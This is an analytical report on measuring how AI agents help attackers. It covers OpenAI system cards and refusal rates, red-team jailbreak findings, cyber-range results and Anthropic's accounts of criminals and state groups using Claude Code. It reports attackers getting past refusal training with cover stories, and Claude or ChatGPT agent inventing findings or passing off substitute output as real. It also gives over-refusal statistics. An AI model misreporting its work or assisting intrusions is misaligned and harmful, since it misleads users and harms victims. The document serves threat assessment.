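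The model's poor performance was a better reason not to worry. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, while people generally complete 70 to 75%. Anthropic also argued that it was safer to introduce computer use early and learn from the problems than to add it later to a more dangerous model.

US elections were approaching, so Anthropic monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. Before launching computer use, Anthropic had also found that the tool could help generate and distribute spam. Any chatbot could already write spam, so the new risk was distribution. Anthropic could switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

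OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts risks by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". Misuse is the case where the user is misaligned. OpenAI's rules for Operator banned fraud, spam, impersonation and harassment, among other things, and its tests covered some new "agentic harms". Operator refused 97% of requests to perform illicit activities, 97% of prohibited financial requests and 100% of searches for sensitive personal data. It also refused many harmless requests, avoiding needless refusals only 55% of the time on OpenAI's standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its newer model o3 in May, both 97% figures rose to 100%, and needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% on the measure OpenAI used for that comparison.

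OpenAI decided that computer use could plausibly affect only two of its existing tests for severe harms, one on biological tools and one on autonomous replication. For cybersecurity (Low) and persuasion (Medium), it carried over GPT-4o's ratings to Operator.

In the biological test, Operator had to use outside resources such as design software and DNA suppliers. OpenAI reported a success rate of 1%, yet on three tasks that it called representative, Operator succeeded 10, 2 and 0 times out of 10. If every task had ten runs, the overall rate would be 1% only if there were about 120 tasks and Operator failed all the others, so the three examples can't have been very representative. In the task with no successes, Operator reached the right web page every time and then misread or miscounted a long string of letters in the screenshot. A person at the keyboard could have copied the string in seconds,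 but this test, like the autonomy tests of 2023, measured an agent working alone.

In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to selected developers for use in their own software, and added a section to the card. Developers could change the system prompt, which made jailbreaks easier, and the new access allowed "higher-scale misuse (e.g., automated spam or fraud at greater volume)". OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response, but did not estimate how much additional fraud or spam was likely. Murray and colleagues later tried to estimate this volume uplift.

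### Deep research and answers found online

OpenAI's deep research could read dozens of web pages and write a report with citations. In the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the clearest new misuse risk is to privacy. An agent can combine details about a person's address, relatives, interests and past activities that may be scattered online and reveal little separately. A stalker could do the same with a search engine and a week of work, so the uplift is mostly in execution, even though the output is a written report. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to compile personal information in this way and added a blocklist. It also reported that a red teamer had used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

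OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four of the categories it then tracked, including its first Medium rating for cybersecurity. For the persuasion rating, OpenAI took into account that deep research wrote impressive arguments but was slow and expensive, so it expected anyone running a mass campaign to prefer a cheaper model.

OpenAI published the card after subscribers to its Pro plan had access. According to a statement quoted in the blog post *We're in Deep Research*, OpenAI had tested the model for safety, would keep testing it during the limited release, and would publish the card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. The post criticises OpenAI for treating a limited release as if it didn't count. This is a fair complaint about transparency, since outsiders could not check OpenAI's reasoning while paying customers were using the product.

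Deep research also made OpenAI's own tests harder to interpret. Most were meant to measure whether a model could solve a problem, but a model that browses may find the answer online instead, which OpenAI calls contamination. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". If a past contestant has published a solution, the model can read the flag there without breaking in. Keeping the answers out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model can look them up during the test.

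Some cases can be less clear, such as when a model comes across part of a solution without looking for one, or looks for a solution and finds one for a different challenge. OpenAI said that it was blocking sites with answers, building classifiers to estimate the effect of contamination, and writing new tests that it would never publish. It had published a score of 43% for o3 with browsing on a test of laboratory protocols, but reported a lower score after more decontamination.

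Whether looking things up should count as cheating depends on what the test is for. An attacker doesn't care whether an agent works out a method or finds it online, as GPT-4 may have done in Fang and colleagues' study of known vulnerabilities. But a real company's network has no published solution, so a score that includes looked-up flags overstates what the agent could do there. Turning off browsing understates it, because the agent loses public material that would help in a real attack. A threat model needs scores both with and without browsing, excluding any looked-up flags.

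### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's searching with Operator's browser, and added a terminal (a text interface for running commands and code) and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) names three risks specific to the product. One is misuse, since the user might ask for something harmful. The other two are not misuse: the agent might make a mistake, or instructions hidden in a web page might hijack it.

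Under OpenAI's new rules for harmful tasks, the agent was not to buy regulated goods, gamble, transfer money between accounts, or find or infer personal data that people would expect to stay private. The table shows how often it refused, with Operator's results where OpenAI reported them.

| Type of request | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that invade privacy | 98.5% | | |
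| Disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | 97% | | |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

The new agent failed to refuse high-stakes financial tasks 11% of the time, more than five times as often as Operator on o3. OpenAI did not explain the drop in refusals. It matters less for misuse than it appears, since most people who ask an agent to transfer money are moving their own, and refusals mainly protect them from expensive mistakes. The agent also asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests, but a thief using somebody else's account would simply confirm. These rates describe a product from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful agentic requests, including requests to commit fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

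Besides refusal training, OpenAI's main product-level safeguard against harmful requests was "watch mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch mode seems to have been designed for mistakes and hijacking, and it can't distinguish a criminal from an honest customer. But it does force an attacker to stay at the screen, so the agent saves less of the labour that made it so useful in the invented attack. Asking for confirmation before each email has a similar effect on anyone who wants to send thousands.

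The terminal had limited internet access. It could fetch images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics, but could not send data out freely. OpenAI presented this limit as protection against hijacking, since an agent that can't upload files has fewer ways to leak them. It would also stop a customer from using hacking tools in the terminal against someone else's server. The browser was much less restricted, although OpenAI blocked some sites associated with illegal activity.

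### A High rating without proof

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. OpenAI could release deep research because it had rated that product Medium, whereas the argument for releasing ChatGPT agent depended on its safeguards.

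Eight staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent without refusal training. The agent correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required an extensive search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison in the agent's favour, and ten questions is a small sample. On a separate set of virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. The results suggest that the agent was better than o3 at finding information but had little more underlying knowledge of biology.

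Two virologists from SecureBio also found that they could "stack" requests. The agent could handle questions about background, experimental design and practical problems all at once, where an earlier model would have needed a series of prompts. This saves the user some work and means they need to know less about which question to ask next.

The agent performed less well when it had to carry out tasks itself. When SecureBio asked it to use a biological design program, it failed to get the program running, wrote its own substitute scripts, and presented their output as the program's. An attacker who believed the results could have wasted a lot of time. Seven other experts, who each spent three to five hours with the agent, told OpenAI that its advice approached the level of a specialist and might compress days of research into minutes, but that it was weaker on agentic tasks, partly because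 of glitches and incomplete answers. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI applied its High safeguards to an agent mainly because of information uplift, a concern carried over from 2023. The tools mattered because they made the agent better at research.

OpenAI also tested people with scientific training outside biology. They took quizzes on two topics, one with a search engine and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On the first topic, people with the agent averaged 50.5%, and people without it 44.7%. On the second, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, a benchmark for a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing the same data in the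 other direction would give roughly 0.05 and 0.01, which is evidence against a large effect. A moderate one remains possible. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the effect on the first quiz between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 15. The participants used a version with safeguards, so the result applies to the product and is only weak evidence of how much the model could help someone who got past them.

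### What outside testers made of the safeguards

OpenAI assumed that a would-be bioterrorist would have to question the agent persistently for weeks or months, so it designed safeguards to block dangerous answers and to identify people who kept asking. One classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a second model then judged whether the material was dangerous. The system checked the user's messages, the final answer and the agent's calls to outside tools, which a filter built for a chatbot would not have needed to cover. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material.

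FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It concluded that the system seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

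The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work across many different requests. OpenAI had given AISI its policy text and the monitors' internal reasoning, so an ordinary attacker would have had a harder time. OpenAI patched all seven. Those fixes are a good reason to test before release, but they are weak evidence about how many attacks remained, because each round of testing had turned up more.

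Bans are the weakest part of the argument, because someone willing to spend months on a weapon would presumably also open a second account. In a two-day trial, OpenAI's enforcement team reviewed and banned every active red teamer. The company said it also had measures against people who return under other accounts, but reported no similar trial of those measures.

### Cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where the attacker has to move from one to the next until it reaches a goal, such as a file of customer data. AISI says it uses ranges because real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, while even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation. In a range, an agent also has to decide what to try next and recover from its own mistakes.

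OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini on two ranges, with browsing turned off. The main one imitated the network of a small online shop, and the other was a simpler exercise with two machines. Each model tried them in three conditions:

- with only a goal and a login to the first machine
- with a rough plan as well
- with part of the code needed for a solution

In July 2025, no model solved either range in the first two conditions. In the online shop, the models found some of the servers but rarely got further unaided. When given the partial code, all three models solved both ranges with high accuracy. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, which is about removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up.

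The third condition deserves more attention than OpenAI gave it. Someone who already has part of the code is closer to an experienced criminal than to a novice, and the models could help that person finish. The labour saved would depend on how much of the work was already in the supplied code, which OpenAI did not specify. OpenAI also did not say what range score would have counted as High, so it is hard to tell how far below the threshold the agent was.

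These results are now badly out of date. The table adds AISI's results from 2026.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete solutions without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Online shop (OpenAI) | ChatGPT agent, o3, o4-mini | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones (AISI) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones (AISI) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (AISI) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
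| December 2026 | Zero Energy (AISI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (AISI) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (AISI) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Mythos Preview results came from a later version of the model than the one AISI first tested. A developer who relies on an early test can therefore underestimate a later version with the same name.

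Zero Energy is much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, so the agents had to find weaknesses the designers did not know about. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

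*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports a similar jump. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The difference was smaller on tests of single skills, where the older model was already strong. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in putting steps together, an ability that ChatGPT agent lacked in 2025.

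Zero Energy leaves out much of a real attack. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what OpenAI's ordinary customers can get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. The network had automated controls but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker would have after breaking in, but without any passwords. The test is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving the range does not show the most the models can do.

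The relevant comparison for the five-hour solution to Zero Energy is the time a skilled person would need to attack the same network. Some news coverage instead compared it with the five months AISI took to build Zero Energy, which, as Thesis9 points out, compares passing a test with making one. AISI has something close to a human baseline for shorter, single-skill tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of these and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fixed computing budget, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. With the same budget, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI had no tasks long enough to find its limit.

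## What attackers have been seen to delegate, 2025 to 2026

Cyber ranges show what a model can do in a test. AI companies also have records of what attackers do with their models, because customers' requests pass through the companies' servers. From August 2025 onwards, Anthropic published several accounts of attackers who used its model Claude to carry out parts of real intrusions. These accounts are the most detailed evidence of execution uplift outside a laboratory, but the information about how much of the work Claude did comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which sells the model.

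### An extortion campaign run with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes an attacker who stole data from organisations and threatened to release it. The attacker used Claude Code, a coding agent that runs the commands it writes. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

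Claude had a part in every phase of the operation. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs so that security software would miss them. It then copied the victims' files off their networks, sorted them, worked out from the financial records how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker supplied a file of standing instructions containing preferred methods, ways to prioritise targets, and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing.

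The ransom notes cited each victim's financial figures, number of employees and regulatory worries. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* forecast that agents would make such tailoring cheap, and this attacker was already using an agent for it in 2025.

It is harder to tell how closely the attacker supervised the work. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November Anthropic wrote that, in the same campaign, humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

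These descriptions are compatible if the attacker gave frequent orders and Claude filled in the details. The August account of the live intrusions supports this reading, since it describes Claude's role in them as operational support and guidance. But the instruction file, summaries and ransom notes in the report are simulated examples, so readers can't use them to tell who decided what. Anthropic also did not say how many hours the attacker spent, which readers would need to know to estimate how many more attacks the agent made possible.

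### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The attackers in the next case supervised the AI much less. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

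The group had built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. This got them past Claude's refusal training long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them.

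A person started each attack by entering a target. Claude then worked until it needed a decision that the attackers had reserved for themselves. Anthropic gives two examples with times.

| Stage | Claude's work | Claude's time | Human decision | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Maps the target's systems, finds a weakness, writes and tests an exploit, then uses it | 1–4 hours | Whether to go ahead with the exploit | 2–10 minutes |
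| Taking data | Logs in with stolen credentials, copies a database, sorts the contents by value and writes a summary | 2–6 hours | Which data to keep | 5–20 minutes |

People also decided whether Claude could use stolen credentials to move further into a network.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that human effort made up 10 to 20% of the total. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the human share of the time is only about 4 or 5%. The rest of the human effort may have gone into setting up attacks and checking results, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown.

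The estimate was based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the campaign sustained several operations per second, faster than a person could type. This speed is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show how much human work the AI replaced, since conventional hacking scripts are just as fast. The number of requests is also a poor measure, because a thousand routine checks might replace one command from a person with a scanner, while a single decision about which system to enter might replace a day of expert work.

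Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein estimated that a campaign like this would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. But he said that people had built the scaffold, and that this was the hardest part.

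Leaving out the time spent building the scaffold can make the labour saving look much larger than it is. In an invented example, a scaffold takes 1,000 hours to build and cuts the labour per target from 100 hours to 10. Attacking 30 targets would then take 1,300 hours instead of 3,000, so the attackers' labour would fall by a factor of 2.3, not 10. With fewer than 12 targets, building the scaffold would take more hours than it saved. But the attackers can reuse the scaffold in the next campaign, and anyone who gets a copy saves the 1,000 hours.

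Outside specialists had doubts about the case. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, thought the disclosure valuable but pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had stepped in. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing.

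Beaumont's point about techniques is not evidence against execution uplift, because somebody still has to run off-the-shelf tools and interpret the results. Easterly's objection is more serious. The published evidence makes it likely that Claude carried out many steps of real intrusions, but it does not establish that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, or rule out that ordinary automation could have done much of the same work.

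### The study of 832 banned accounts

Two striking cases are weak evidence of what most attackers do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

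| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation. A model that writes malware for someone else to use is near the middle of the scale from advice to full execution. The activity in the last row, called lateral movement, is closer to full execution because the attacker is already inside a live network and has to react to what is there. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it. Access to an agent did not set these accounts apart, since 80% of all the accounts had used Claude Code.

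Attackers shifted somewhat towards using the model for work inside compromised systems. Between the first and second halves of the year, searching for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this shift "subtle", and the most common techniques changed little.

Risk scores changed much more. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Each account's score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of components for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact.

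Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding medium- and high-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. This is possible, because Anthropic developed new methods for detecting that kind of activity after both of the 2025 campaigns. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to map, so it can't show how fast the total number of attackers was growing, although Guru and colleagues say the number was rising.

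Guru and colleagues' most important conclusion for threat modelling is that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to danger. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The Chinese espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, and several low-risk ones used more. They attribute the group's higher score to orchestration, meaning that its scaffold let Claude chain the steps and decide what to do next.

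This is plausible, and it fits Irregular's finding that recent models have improved more at long attack scenarios than at single skills. But ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so none of the 13,873 observations records it, and the researchers could not test whether it predicted risk across the 832 accounts. Their main evidence is the one espionage case.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk among the techniques in the data. Accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Some of this difference may come from the scoring method, which counts the model's contribution to the harm.

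### Three attackers from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has sections on surveillance, weapons, fraud and biology, but the section on cyber operations has the longest account of agents at work. In that section, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

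In most of the cyber operations described, Claude executed steps directly or coordinated other agents. Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse", so this majority doesn't show how common such operations are. The table shows three of these operations.

| Attacker | What Claude did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Researched targets, set up phishing sites, ran commands in victims' networks, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Chose the targets and refined the automated workflows | Took email from at least eight organisations |
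| Criminals linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters | Explored unfamiliar systems, wrote and ran scripts, collected credentials and data | Set general goals and made money from the data | Took data on about 200 customers of one software provider |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Helped to develop an exploit, ran reconnaissance through several agents, helped to build a search site for stolen personal data | Chose political targets, directed the agents and published the data | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

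The Russian group's malware workflow shows how an agent can weaken a defence without inventing a new kind of attack. When security companies learn to recognise a malicious program, its makers normally have to spend time changing it. This group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, kept modifying the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now "at least in theory" get past detections faster than defenders can write them, but it does not report how often the workflow succeeded or how long each round took.

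The ShinyHunters cases give the clearest figures for speed. One attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work". The attackers often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to Claude.

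The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model and bill an account. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the attacker's requests were mixed in with theirs.

Some attackers no longer had to build a scaffold. Anthropic found several, including the hacktivist, using PentAGI, a public framework for automated security testing, or similar software. These attackers avoided most of the 1,000 hours in the earlier calculation, so automation could be worthwhile for a single person with only a few targets.

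Even in the most automated operations, people usually kept the decisions that mattered most to them. Anthropic found that they were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Some narrow tasks ran without anyone's involvement, such as scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens. Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", because in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. A threshold limited to attacks "without human intervention", like OpenAI's in 2023, would not have covered those breaches.

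The cases give only limited support to Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic's attribution of the Russian campaign is consistent with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. In a fourth case, two Chinese undergraduates helped run an automated search for software flaws, but they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company. The hacktivist may have been less experienced, though this is hard to judge because Claude helped write some of the tools. The cases are better evidence that a skilled person can now do the work of several people than that a novice can do the work of an expert.

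### What AI companies can and cannot see

OpenAI's reports describe much less delegation. In its October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. In one case, accounts with apparent links to Chinese intelligence used ChatGPT to support phishing and scripting in operations against Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

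OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mainly presented case studies of scams and covert influence campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the campaign's published research apparently came from local employees who did not know whom they were working for. So the attackers left much of the work to people even though they had AI.

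The difference between the two companies' attackers may be real, perhaps because Claude Code was better suited to intrusions than the OpenAI products in these cases. But each company chose which cases to publish, so the difference may reflect those choices. OpenAI's conclusion is also about new abilities rather than speed. An attacker who carries out an old method faster has gained execution uplift, even if the model provided no new ability.

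An AI company can usually see only the part of an attack that uses its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. OpenAI might see someone ask for a phishing email and never learn that another company's agent used the stolen password. Stolen API keys make even a company's own records harder to interpret, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. If attackers run an open model on their own machines, no AI company can see how they use it.

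The attackers these companies catch may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group had little reason to use a closely monitored American model when it could build its own. She suggested the group wanted publicity. No direct evidence supports that motive, but these reports probably underrepresent careful attackers who have alternatives.

Commercial interests could distort the reports in either direction. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, and its November report recommends that security teams start using AI, so it benefits if readers think Claude is powerful. OpenAI benefits if readers think its models give criminals nothing new. But Anthropic published Claude's errors along with its successes, and it is embarrassing for a company to admit that its product helped spies break into government agencies, so exaggeration is a more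 realistic worry than invention.

Outsiders can now check some of the facts. Anthropic's September report includes technical traces of several attacks. Beaumont had noted the lack of such traces the previous November. Microsoft had published its own report in July on a method the Russian group used to reach hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report corroborates the attack, but not Claude's part in it, which only Anthropic could observe.

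None of these reports has a comparison group. Anthropic describes an attack that went from a stolen token to full control in three hours, but does not say how long similar criminals took without AI. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is an experienced investigator's judgement, not a measurement. The reports are therefore much better evidence of which steps attackers delegated than of how much they gained by it.

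### What defenders saw

Governments and security companies see attacks from the victim's side, including attacks that used open models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow, because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

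On November 24, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers had combined frameworks designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the officials stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave agents "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already had. They still described the frameworks as an uplift because agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run.

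In an earlier forecast covering the years to 2027, the NCSC similarly predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, not by creating new kinds of threat.

An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little direction an agent may need. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying which services to examine or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of flaw. Loui said that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegated decisions to agents. He also said that even older open models such as DeepSeek's could be effective with a good scaffold, that their safeguards were easy to overcome,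 and that an attacker who met a refusal could start a new session.

The NCSC judged that the weaknesses in the incidents it had seen were familiar, but Anthropic's cases include some exceptions. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The Chinese students' group had an automated workflow that produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. Still, Anthropic agrees with the NCSC that the attacks were mostly familiar and that their economics had changed.

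Familiar attacks are easier to stop. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks were noisy enough for defenders to detect, though future ones might be stealthier. Murray and colleagues cited the risk of detection as one reason attackers might not make many more attempts, even when each attempt took little time or money. But noise matters less if nobody is monitoring the network, and an agent that checks everything will eventually find a forgotten password that a person would have missed.

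There are also early signs that successful attacks are increasing. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which reported that breaches had risen by between 30% and 100%. Some were turning victims away because they had no capacity left. The companies blamed AI for making vulnerabilities easier to find, but they sell protection against such attacks, and a survey of this kind cannot separate AI's effect from other causes.

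The 30 to 100% increase in the survey could come from agents having a very large effect on a few attackers or a small effect on many, or it could have had little to do with AI. For example, if one attacker in ten adopted agents and became ten times as productive, while the others carried on as before, total breaches would rise by 90%.

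## What to compare an agent with when search is no longer the alternative

One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours with Claude's help, but the report does not show how long this would have taken without Claude. The trials of early 2024 used internet search as the alternative. This attacker could have used a search engine to learn how cloud systems work, but would still have had to break into them.

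The objection to the search baseline is that a search engine can't carry out steps for an attacker, as an agent can. When a chatbot explains how to do something, a web page can often explain it too, and the attacker still has to do the same work afterwards, so comparing the two explanations is a fair way to measure what the chatbot added. When an agent copies a database or sorts stolen files, the alternative is for a person or another tool to do that work, and the agent's uplift depends on which person or tool it would be.

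Comparing an agent with a search engine can understate or overstate the risk the agent adds. If researchers score only knowledge, an agent that finds a public exploit and runs it seems to add nothing, because anyone could have found the exploit. If they score completed tasks under a time limit, almost any software that does the task looks dangerous, including scanners that security staff have used for decades.

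### The other ways to get a step done

An attacker without the agent could do the step themselves, hire someone, buy a criminal service, use ordinary automation such as scripts and scanners, or use another AI model.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | What the model adds to public information | Ignores the work of using the information |
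| Doing it oneself | Labour and skill saved | Depends on the person: the same agent can look poor beside an expert and brilliant beside a novice |
| Hiring someone | Money saved | Ordinary wages understate the price, because most people would refuse the job |
| Criminal service | What the agent adds to an existing market | Sellers may not offer the step, and their prices may already reflect their own use of AI |
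| Ordinary automation | What the agent's flexibility adds | Assumes that the attacker can set up the tools and interpret the results |
| Another AI model | What one release adds | Hides what earlier releases have already added |

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. An extortionist has stolen 30,000 files and wants to find the few that would embarrass the victim most. Reading them all at a minute each would take 500 hours, and the extortionist values their time at $20 an hour. An agent sorts the files for $100 in fees, and the extortionist spends 10 hours checking the results, so the total cost is $300. Each alternative below gives an equally good result.

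| Alternative | What it takes | Cost | Compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the files oneself, with a search engine for advice | 500 hours | $10,000 | 33 times |
| Hiring readers | 500 hours at $12, plus 20 hours of supervision | $6,400 | 21 times |
| Paying a criminal service | A $3,000 fee, plus 5 hours | $3,100 | 10 times |
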